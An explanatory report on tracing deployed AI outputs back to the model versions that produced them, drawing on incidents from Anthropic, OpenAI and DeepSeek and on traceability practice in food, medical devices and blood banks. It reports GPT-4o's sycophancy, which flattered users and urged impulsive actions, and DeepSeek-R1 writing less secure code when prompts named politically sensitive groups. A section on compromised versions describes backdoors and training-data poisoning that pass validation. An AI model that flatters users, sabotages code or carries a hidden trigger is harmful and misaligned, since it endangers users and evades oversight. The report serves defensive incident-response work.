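# Tracing deployed artifacts back to AI model versions when a flaw is found

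## What does it mean to trace the outputs of a flawed model version?

Artifact tracing in AI means connecting the things AI models have made to the model versions that made them. An artifact is anything a model produced that is still in use, such as a block of code, a document, an image, a decision on a loan application, or data that later trained another model. Tracing matters most when a model version turns out to have a flaw. The provider (the organisation that develops the model or offers it to others) can replace that version with a better one, but this doesn't change code that customers merged into their own products months earlier. Somebody has to find that code, and their chances of finding it depend on the records people kept while the model was running.

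Weak passwords are a real example of flawed model outputs. *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 report by the security firm Irregular, describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character string appeared 18 times. Strength calculators rated a password of this kind at roughly 100 bits of entropy, meaning that a guesser would need about 2^100 attempts. But based on these results, a guesser who knew the model's most common password would succeed on the first attempt about a third of the time. Models from OpenAI and Google had their own predictable patterns. Coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision, sometimes put such passwords into the settings of a new database when the developer had never mentioned passwords.

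Developers can prevent this fairly easily by directing their agents to a proper random generator. Fixing the passwords already in use is harder. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, includes the experts' advice to change them. That advice is sound, but it doesn't much help people who don't know an AI chose their password.

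GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, collected 8,000 passwords from 40 AI models, built statistical profiles of them, and compared the profiles with 34 million passwords that had appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 of the GitHub passwords as AI-generated, which is less than one in a thousand, and does not consider the problem widespread. Claude's coding agent can add a label naming itself as co-author of a commit, which is a saved change to a code base. Of the 8,700 commits containing a password that an Anthropic model had probably generated, only 41 had this label.

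There is decent evidence that models also repeat security holes that lack the recognisable shape of a password. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, ran an AI-code detector over the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. They found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, and suspect that the projects shared models rather than programmers. Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, built a table for each model that links visible features of a web application, such as a login form, to the holes that model tends to leave. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the table correctly predicted at least one hole in up to 94% of internal business tools, even though the researchers had built it from other kinds of application. Automated scanners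 decided what counted as a hole, so their errors affect this figure. An attacker who knows which model wrote a website can therefore better guess what holes it has, which is a reason to be careful about who can read a record of the model's identity.

In a hard case, a popular coding model writes the same security hole into the password-reset page of every application it builds, thousands of companies merge the code, and nobody notices for a year. The volume of agent-written code is large. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites Google's figure that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

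### Forward and backward traces

A backward trace starts from an artifact and looks for the version that produced it, to find where a defect came from. A forward trace starts from a flawed version and looks for every artifact it produced, to find how far the damage could extend. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, require both for what they call traceability, meaning that people should be able to list and verify everything that any item in an AI system came from and everything that came from it. They use "artifact" more broadly, to include datasets and models as well as outputs.

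When a model version is found to be flawed, people need to trace forward from that version to the places where its outputs ended up. Most working tools trace backward, from a flawed artifact to its source. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker, is a careful example. It takes a published vulnerability, finds the commit that fixed it, and uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the vulnerability. It then checks that commit for signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, and has a language model judge whether the commit caused the problem. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 account of the project, the researchers had scanned over 43,000 security advisories and confirmed 74 cases.

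Each of those 74 cases began with a vulnerability that somebody had already found and fixed. The method cannot find the same vulnerability in a project where no one has looked, and it cannot trace code from which a developer has removed the signature. When it succeeds, it usually identifies only a tool, which may run many model versions.

Tracing in the other direction, from a dataset to the models built from it, has failed publicly at least once. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset LAION-5B. Developers had trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on its five billion captioned images. The researchers recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this because no software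 connected the dataset to the models descended from it.

Forward tracing is much harder than backward tracing because it needs a record for every artifact, stored where the searcher can reach it and searchable by model version. A backward trace needs only one good record, attached to the artifact in hand. The information for a forward trace is also split between organisations. The provider can know which customers called a version and when, while the deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product) knows which outputs it kept and where they went.

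Backward and forward traces also fail differently. When a backward trace fails, it returns nothing, so the searcher knows it failed. A forward trace that misses most of its targets still returns a list that looks fine. It therefore helps to judge a trace's completeness (the share of truly affected artifacts that it finds) separately from its precision (the share of flagged artifacts that are truly affected). If GitGuardian's classification is roughly right, a search for Claude's co-author label would have had a completeness of about 0.5% for those Anthropic passwords, possibly with excellent precision. How much precision matters depends on the remedy. Changing a safe password takes a few minutes, whereas reopening a sound medical decision takes a good deal more time and effort.

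### What a record has to name

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. A model version is one fixed set of weights. A product name can refer to more than one version, because a provider can change the weights behind it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, in which its score fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A record that gives only "GPT-4" does not distinguish the model at the start of that period from the model at the end.

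Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot is a dated name that the provider promises to keep pointing to the same version. An alias, such as a "latest" label, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. An alias is useful in a trace only with the time of the call and a history of what the alias pointed to. With those, an investigator can check whether the call fell inside the flaw window, the period during which the flawed version was producing outputs.

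The serving configuration also belongs in the record. It includes everything besides the weights that shapes an output: hardware, software build, system prompt (the provider's or deployer's standing instructions), reasoning effort, tools, and the routing that determines which model handles a request. In a bare conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the guessable passwords described above. Inside Anthropic's coding agent, where it could run commands, it typically called a secure random generator instead, although changing "generate a password" to "suggest a password" was enough to bring the guessable passwords back. A search by weights alone would therefore flag many good passwords.

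Most of this information, if anyone keeps it, starts out in a log, a list of events that software writes as they happen. A provider's log might hold one line per call, with the time, the model and a request ID that identifies the call. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026), which proposes receipts for each request to a hosted model, notes that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data, has separate fields for the model a customer requested and the model that responded, and only the second is useful in a trace.

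A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Two people can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing hashes, which is useful for models anyone can download. Customers of a hosted model typically never receive the weights, so they have nothing to hash. A hash also doesn't show how the weights were produced. Training the same model twice on the same machines gives different weights, so nobody can check a model's origins by repeating the training and comparing.

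A provenance record is a stored record of what produced an artifact, when, and under which settings. A log line becomes part of one when it is linked to the specific file, image or decision that the call produced. A model card, in which a provider describes a model's purpose and limits, is not a provenance record because it does not describe any particular output. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a scale for text: no record (T0); informal notes (T1); saved prompts or excerpts (T2); full logs with model names or versions, dates and settings (T3); and provenance that an outsider can verify, for instance through signed metadata (T4). Searching by model version requires T3, since saved prompts alone do not identify the model. For production systems, Cesarano and Monperrus want every response to carry identifiers for the weights, prompt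 template, search index, safety filters and sampling settings behind it. They add that no mainstream serving software does this.

### Recall, withdrawal and correction

The terms for handling faulty products are older than AI. In European product-safety law, a recall brings back products that consumers already have, while a withdrawal keeps products in the supply chain from reaching the market. A correction repairs, patches or relabels a product where it is. Post-market surveillance is the maker's duty to monitor a product after sale to learn of faults in time to act.

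Writers on AI have adopted the term "recall". A 2023 definition in *AI and Ethics* covers any action that temporarily or permanently prevents use of a faulty AI system and so avoids its harmful effects. Blocking access to a cloud service is therefore enough. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* turns this approach into guidance for organisations by adapting an international standard for consumer recalls. Under this guidance, organisations should be able to trace the system rather than its outputs, locating every instance in use, the people responsible and the users affected. The remedies for cloud software are remote deactivation, patching, rollback and limits on access.

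EU law is similar. The AI Act's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure that aims to return to the provider, take out of service or disable an AI system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. Post-market monitoring is what providers do to collect and review experience from a system's use, so that they can spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, left these three definitions unchanged.

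All of them concern the system rather than its past outputs. This is a little odd in the Act's case, because Article 3 defines an AI system partly through its outputs, "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". But an output such as a refused loan is not itself an AI system, and disabling the system that refused it does not reopen the application. The 2023 definition comes closer to covering outputs, because its purpose is to avoid harmful effects, which old outputs can certainly cause, but the action it calls for is still to stop people using the system.

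The same goes for the practical advice to companies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous: block particular users, slow the rate of requests, filter outputs, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. These measures all limit what people can get from the model from then on. In the follow-up stage, the developer repairs the model, restores service and learns from the incident.

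Recalling most consumer goods removes the hazard, because the returned product is the thing that could hurt someone. Shutting down a flawed AI model is right, but it leaves the model's earlier outputs in circulation, just as switching off a faulty mixer in a bakery leaves yesterday's loaves in the shops. Meta took down Galactica, its model for scientists, three days after launching it in November 2022, but that did not remove any fabricated papers users had already saved. Stopping the model does help the later search, because it closes the flaw window and so fixes the number of artifacts to find.

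### Flawed and compromised versions

A flawed version has a defect that nobody intended. For example, models from Anthropic and OpenAI generate guessable passwords because language models pick likely text. A compromised version is one that an attacker has interfered with, by altering the weights, planting material in the training data, or hijacking the service that delivers the outputs. All three are realistic. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a software package developers use to call AI models, and stole cloud credentials through it. They also cite work by Carlini and colleagues in which contaminating 0.01% of a training set was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's chosen trigger.

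The difference matters because reviewers can usually estimate how common an honest defect is by sampling. Suppose they draw 300 outputs of a flawed version at random and find the defect in none of them. If 1% of all its outputs had the defect, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers can also check only the kind of output the defect affects, for example by skipping spreadsheets when the defect is guessable passwords.

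Neither shortcut works for a backdoor. The flaw may appear in practically no outputs from ordinary inputs but in close to all outputs from inputs the attacker chose, and a random sample will almost never include the attacker's inputs. Gu and colleagues showed that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation while an attacker controls it through such inputs. A pattern search like GitGuardian's doesn't work either, because the attacker chose both the trigger and the effect, so investigators don't know what to search for. The only safe starting point is to suspect every output from the flaw window, which means finding outputs by version and date.

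The records may also be unreliable. An attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a poisoned model with valid signed statements about its origin, because the legitimate system signed them. If no one knows when the intrusion began, the start of the flaw window may also be uncertain.

Treating every output as suspect takes a lot of work, and investigators can sometimes narrow the search by recovering a poisoned model's trigger or by establishing that a hijacked service copied secrets without altering any outputs. But when they first discover a flaw, they may not know what kind of problem they have, because a model poisoned to leave a security hole in every password-reset page looks just like one that does so by accident. The cautious course is to preserve the records for every output in the window, even those that seem unrelated to the known fault, because investigators can only widen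 the search later if the records still exist.

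## Which flaws came to light after a model version's outputs were in use?

Since 2025, AI companies have publicly explained several flaws that degraded their models' outputs for days or weeks, and outside researchers have found others. Only some of these flaws were in the model weights. In the two episodes that Anthropic has documented most fully, the flaws were in the servers or in a product's settings. No attacker appears to have caused any of the flaws below, so none seems to have posed the harder problem of a compromised version. Even so, users could rarely have listed the outputs that needed rechecking.

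### Anthropic's serving faults, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in this system.

The longest-lasting bug misrouted requests. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for a version with a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or a piece of one. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the problem grew. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure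 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

A customer could see from its own log that a call went to Sonnet 4 in August, but not which servers handled it. Only about one in 125 Sonnet 4 outputs from the first weeks came from a wrong server, and some of those would have been fine, so checking every output would have found few flaws. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a customer who found one odd answer had good reason to check the rest of that conversation. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted calls was much lower on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

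The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only for customers who used Anthropic directly. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected. This is the easiest of the three faults to search for, because a customer can scan saved English text for Thai characters without knowing anything about the servers. The syntax errors are also fairly harmless in the long run, since most of them stop a program from running.

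The compiler fault affected token selection. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code picks from the likeliest ones. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which accepts some errors among the less likely of them. Claude calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processors work natively with 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out of consideration.

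Engineers had added a workaround for a symptom of this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug, in which approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on what other customers are sending, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

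A customer could not have found these outputs by checking a log or rerunning the old prompts. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September, and did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, where it rolled back the change as a precaution, so nobody knows how many Sonnet 4 outputs the compiler spoiled, if any.

All of this took weeks to diagnose. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces the company's explanation that its privacy controls also kept engineers from examining bad conversations that users had not reported. That is a good reason for slow diagnosis but a weaker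 one for not telling customers which of their requests had been misrouted, because a record of which server handled which request ID need not contain any of the conversation.

Anthropic's public notices also changed as the investigation went on. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, listed two faults with dates. One had affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the other had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 on 12 September, but did not give dates for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until its postmortem on 17 September. A customer who searched their logs based on the 9 September notice would have missed every Opus output and had to search again eight days later. The notice contains no advice about past outputs.

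### Claude Code's settings, March to April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, and this time the cause was in the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a company that called Opus 4.6 directly in March avoided the problems, while a Claude Code user got worse results from the same weights. A record naming only the model version would not show which outputs came from which.

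On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff. It's debatable whether this was a flaw, since the model did what medium effort is meant to do. A user who wanted to find the affected work would need to know each session's effort setting, because those who had chosen high effort were unaffected.

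The bug of 26 March was more clearly a fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can refer to why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, but the code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

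The change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as the usual tests. Two unrelated experiments happened to hide the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

Users could have traced this fault best. Anyone with saved sessions could find those that used Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 between 26 March and 10 April, look for gaps of more than an hour, and review everything that followed. The fix came in a numbered release, so a computer that updated late presumably kept the bug for longer, and the program's version number is a safer guide than the date. Some users have the files for this, and InfoQ (2026) describes a customer's audit of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions. But nobody could have run this search before 23 April, when Anthropic published the condition that set off the bug.

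On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When complaints continued, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April. InfoQ quotes a user who had blamed instructions to be concise for the model answering without re-reading the source material, and who had found a workaround that improved the results. This fits Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's experience is weak evidence of how large the effect was for everyone else.

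A 3% drop makes the affected outputs hard to trace. If it means that about three more tasks in every hundred failed, nobody could identify those three, because some tasks fail under the better prompt too. A developer can at most list all the work done under the faulty setting, most of which is no worse than it would have been otherwise. When a flaw makes outputs slightly worse on average, there may be no definite set of affected artifacts to check a trace against for completeness.

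Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic that each change affected. It wrote that each had affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, that security professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. This fairly compensated users for wasted calls, especially as the reasoning bug had probably made them use up their allowance faster, but it did not address the code they had already merged.

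Some reported declines in performance are never traced to a fault with a start and end date. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, describes an investigation that found no single large problem. The team blamed a mixture of smaller bugs and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the context window. Users who suspected Codex's work from that autumn therefore had no specific period to search for flawed output.

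### Flaws in the weights

OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o is the clearest case of a provider releasing faulty weights and then withdrawing them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated the model behind ChatGPT but kept the name GPT-4o. The update's training included reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's responses and adjust its weights to favour the higher-scoring ones. One new score came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which looked good alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

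Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, none of those required for launch measured flattery, and a small trial group of users liked the new version, so the company released it. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

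In under a week, a ChatGPT user could have talked to the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with an altered system prompt, all called GPT-4o. The user could still have listed the affected conversations fairly well by date, because after Friday the update was serving everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and only conversations from the two changeovers were in doubt. It is harder to trace what users did with the answers, because OpenAI recognised that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a saved chat does not show whether somebody acted on it. The company admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and promised to announce such changes in future, with their known limitations. In its account, it did not suggest that users revisit advice from those days.

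DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a flaw that depends on what the prompt contains. The security firm CrowdStrike reported it on 20 November 2025, ten months after the model's release, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike took 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, which described the customer, for example by asking for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried 121 such descriptions, including none at all, and sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of each piece of code. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

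DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the system, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The model gave 250 responses to each description, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable pieces of code, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so with 120 comparisons a few should appear even if the model had no bias. The overall pattern is better evidence than any one figure. The terms that CrowdStrike found to matter included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), which the Chinese government treats as sensitive. The effect also appeared in a follow-up test, where the researchers asked for a complete web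 application in a prompt that mentioned Uyghurs and several other sensitive terms. DeepSeek-R1 built a working application that never checked who was logged in, leaving the administrator's page open to anyone. The code had severe security holes every time the test was repeated, and in 35% of the repetitions it stored passwords with weak protection or none. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder faults.

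CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training on politically acceptable answers taught the model to associate these names with something bad, which then affected its coding. The researchers say they lack the information to confirm this.

CrowdStrike showed that the fault is in the weights by running the published model without DeepSeek's app or API. Anyone can download those weights, so DeepSeek cannot withdraw them, and the flawed model can stay in use indefinitely. DeepSeek also has no logs of the copies that other people run, so only deployers could trace the affected code, and only if they had recorded the system prompt as well as the model. The flaw may also have spread through DeepSeek-R1's outputs. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing one on R1's responses, and found that it often had even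 stronger biases. It most likely learned them from those responses, though only a test of the smaller model before that training could settle this.

### Why the remedies look only forward

Providers notice a failed request far sooner than a bad answer. On 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began failing at a rate of around 10%, and the company posted its first notice six minutes later, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records. The quality faults above took between several days and ten months to explain:

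| Fault | Where it lay | Flaw window | From start to first public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouting | Serving | 5 August to 4 September 2025; last rollout of the fix by 18 September | 35 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | Serving | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 23 days |
| Claude: compiler fault | Serving | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 14 days |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Product settings | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 50 days |
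| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Product code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-4o: excessive agreement | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | 4 to 7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1: insecure code | Weights | From January 2025, no end | 10 months |

The provider had usually fixed the fault by the time users could read an explanation, but the work already done with the flawed version remained. The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, such as more sensitive evaluations, slower rollouts and better release notes, all concerned later outputs. CrowdStrike also looked ahead, urging companies to test coding assistants in their own environment before relying on them.

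Telling every Sonnet 4 customer to review a month of work because 0.8% of requests had gone to the wrong server would have taken far more effort than it saved, and developers are supposed to review generated code anyway. But Anthropic could presumably have told many of the affected Claude Code users which sessions to check. It reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, so it must have been able to connect misrouted requests with users, at least in a sample.

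No provider appears to have publicly told customers to re-check past outputs since June 2026, although one could have written to customers privately. Providers' public notices often leave it unclear whether there is anything to re-check. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, turns out to concern failed requests, which leave no artifacts. OpenAI opened *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October by saying it was investigating a potential issue in three parts of its API, so customers could not tell from that first post whether the model was giving worse answers or just slow ones. The title of GitHub's November notice about a coding model, *MAI Code 2 Degredation* (2026), is similarly uninformative.

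*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. None of the titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592 describes a provider asking customers to revisit earlier outputs. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it would miss a private email to customers. The nearest case is the chat platform Discord, where automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Discord is well placed to reverse these bans because it has a record of each one. Many of the incidents in another group of 19 involve invented quotations or citations in court filings and reports. Judges and readers tend to find these one document at a time, when they check a reference.

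Of these cases, only the predictable passwords came with a remedy for outputs already in use. The OECD's incident entry includes advice to change them, which came from outside experts rather than from the companies whose models had generated the passwords. The search can't be limited to a particular period, since several companies' latest models shared the flaw, but some of the passwords are easy to recognise. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* prints Claude's most frequent one, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, and any company can search its own systems for that string.

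## How do other industries find everything a bad batch or process produced?

Food companies, medical device makers, blood banks and the companies that issue security certificates for websites have had to find faulty items after distributing them. They put an identifier on each item and record it when the item changes hands. The certificate industry publishes unusually detailed accounts of its searches. In both large cases below, the issuer had a list of affected certificates before the deadline for cancelling them but still missed it.

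### Lot codes in food

A lot is a quantity of food that a company makes or packs under the same conditions and marks with the same code. In the traditional approach, each company records only who supplied it and whom it supplied. Trustwell, which sells food-safety software, calls this "one-up/one-back". An investigator who starts from a sick customer asks the shop for its supplier, then asks that supplier for its own, and so on back to the farm. Finding everyone else who bought the same food means tracing it forward through every company that received it, and a single company with poor records can end the search.

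The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for riskier foods under section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act. Companies must record certain facts, called key data elements, at each critical tracking event, such as harvesting, cooling, packing, shipping or receiving, and link them to the food's traceability lot code, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Transformational Food Traceability Rule* (2022), a law firm's summary. For example, a packer gives a pallet of lettuce a code, and the distributor and the shop record the same code when they receive the pallet. A company that chops the lettuce into bagged salad gives the salad a new code and records which lettuce went into it. Companies must supply these records within 24 hours of an FDA request, according to NC State Extension's *FDA FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule*. The FDA can then ask many companies about one code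 at once, which should be much faster than tracing the food from one company to the next.

The rule was due to apply from 20 January 2026. FoodNavigator's *What do CPG brands need to know about the updated FSMA 204?* (2026) reports that the FDA extended the deadline to 20 July 2028 to "ensure coordination between supply chain partners", although NC State Extension's page still called the extension a proposal in May 2026. Until companies have to comply, there will be little evidence on how many can meet the 24-hour limit. AI tracing needs similar coordination, because a provider's request IDs are only useful if deployers keep them, just as a company's lot codes are only useful if its suppliers and customers record the same ones.

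*Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, a 2004 report by Golan, Krissoff and colleagues for the US Department of Agriculture, compares tracing systems by their breadth, depth and precision. Breadth is the amount of information a system records about each item. Depth is how far back or forward along the supply chain the system follows it. Precision is how exactly the system can pinpoint an item, which this section calls "fineness" to avoid confusion with the precision of a trace. A system that tracks individual cows is finer than one that tracks herds. A grain shipper that accepts very few genetically engineered kernels in a conventional shipment needs a finer system than one that accepts more.

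No company can afford to maximize all three. A system that let shoppers scan a packet of beef and see the animal's birthplace, lineage and vaccinations would not help them find out whether the barn had a bacterial problem if nobody had recorded that. AI logs have the same weakness. A customer's log of the full prompt of every call would not have shown which Claude requests were misrouted in August 2025.

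Lot size largely determines the size of a recall. Suppose a factory fills 6,000 jars an hour for eight hours, then finds that a loose part spoiled 2,000 of them during one hour. If every jar from that day has the same code, the factory has to recall all 48,000, and about 4% of them are bad. If it changes the code every hour, it recalls 6,000, and a third of them are bad. Smaller lots require more codes and records, so a factory that rarely has faults may sensibly prefer large ones.

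An AI customer's smallest lot is the smallest group of outputs that its records can separate from the rest. During the misrouting fault, that lot was all of the customer's Sonnet 4 output from August. If Anthropic had returned a short code with each response identifying the group of servers that produced it, the affected outputs would have formed their own lot. Storing such a code costs almost nothing, whereas smaller lots raise a factory's costs.

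### Device identifiers

Most medical devices sold in the US have a unique device identifier (UDI) on the label and package, in plain text and in a scannable form. FDA's rule *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) introduced the UDI. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, divides it into two parts. The device identifier is fixed and names the company and the specific version or model. The production identifier varies by unit or batch and can include the lot number, serial number, expiry date and date of manufacture. For software, the production identifier includes the version number.

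Because the identifier has two parts, a manufacturer can match its search to the type of fault. If a pacemaker's design is wrong, the manufacturer needs to find every unit with that device identifier. If a machine was badly set for one shift, the manufacturer needs only certain lots, and if one unit failed inspection but was shipped by mistake, it needs one serial number. AI faults similarly require different searches, by model version for the insecure code from DeepSeek-R1, and by product release and settings for the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

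However, the production identifier contains the lot or serial number only when the device's label has one, so some devices can be traced no further than their model. The FDA also has separate rules on when a changed program needs a new device identifier.

The labeler must apply the unique device identifier (UDI) to a medical device. According to FDA's *UDI Basics*, the labeler is usually the manufacturer, but can be a company that repackages or relabels devices, reprocesses single-use ones or assembles them into kits. The same arrangement makes sense for AI, since many people use a model only through another company's product, and that company may be the only one able to mark the model's output.

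The labeler also sends product information to an FDA database, but the database describes device models and doesn't record where each unit is. To find patients who have a faulty hip joint, someone has to search hospital records, and the search finds only patients whose hospital recorded the UDI. For certain implants and life-supporting devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to track each unit to the patient. The manufacturer then has its own list and doesn't depend on hospitals to search their records. The drawback is that the company holds information about patients it has never met. Most AI providers and deployers would, with good reason, dislike an equivalent arrangement in which the provider knew where every output ended up.

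### Blood look-back

Blood banks face a problem very similar to a compromised model version. A donor's blood passes its tests and hospitals use it, but a later test suggests that the donor may have been infected at the time. The search for the donor's earlier donations is called look-back.

According to FDA guidance on hepatitis C, the disease usually causes no symptoms until the liver is badly damaged, so people can keep giving blood without knowing they are infected. Tests also can't detect the infection during a window period after it begins, so a clean result at the last donation doesn't prove that the donation was safe.

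The search begins with the blood bank's records of what each donor gave and which hospital received it. Suppose a donor gave blood in January and April and tests positive in July. The FDA (2007) rule requires the blood bank to quarantine any earlier donations it still holds that have not expired. It must also test the donor further and tell the hospitals and others that received the rest, so that they can quarantine theirs. If patients have already received the blood, the hospital must notify them as appropriate. A matching rule for hospitals in the Federal Register mentions the need for testing and counselling, and extends the retention period for transfusion records to ten years.

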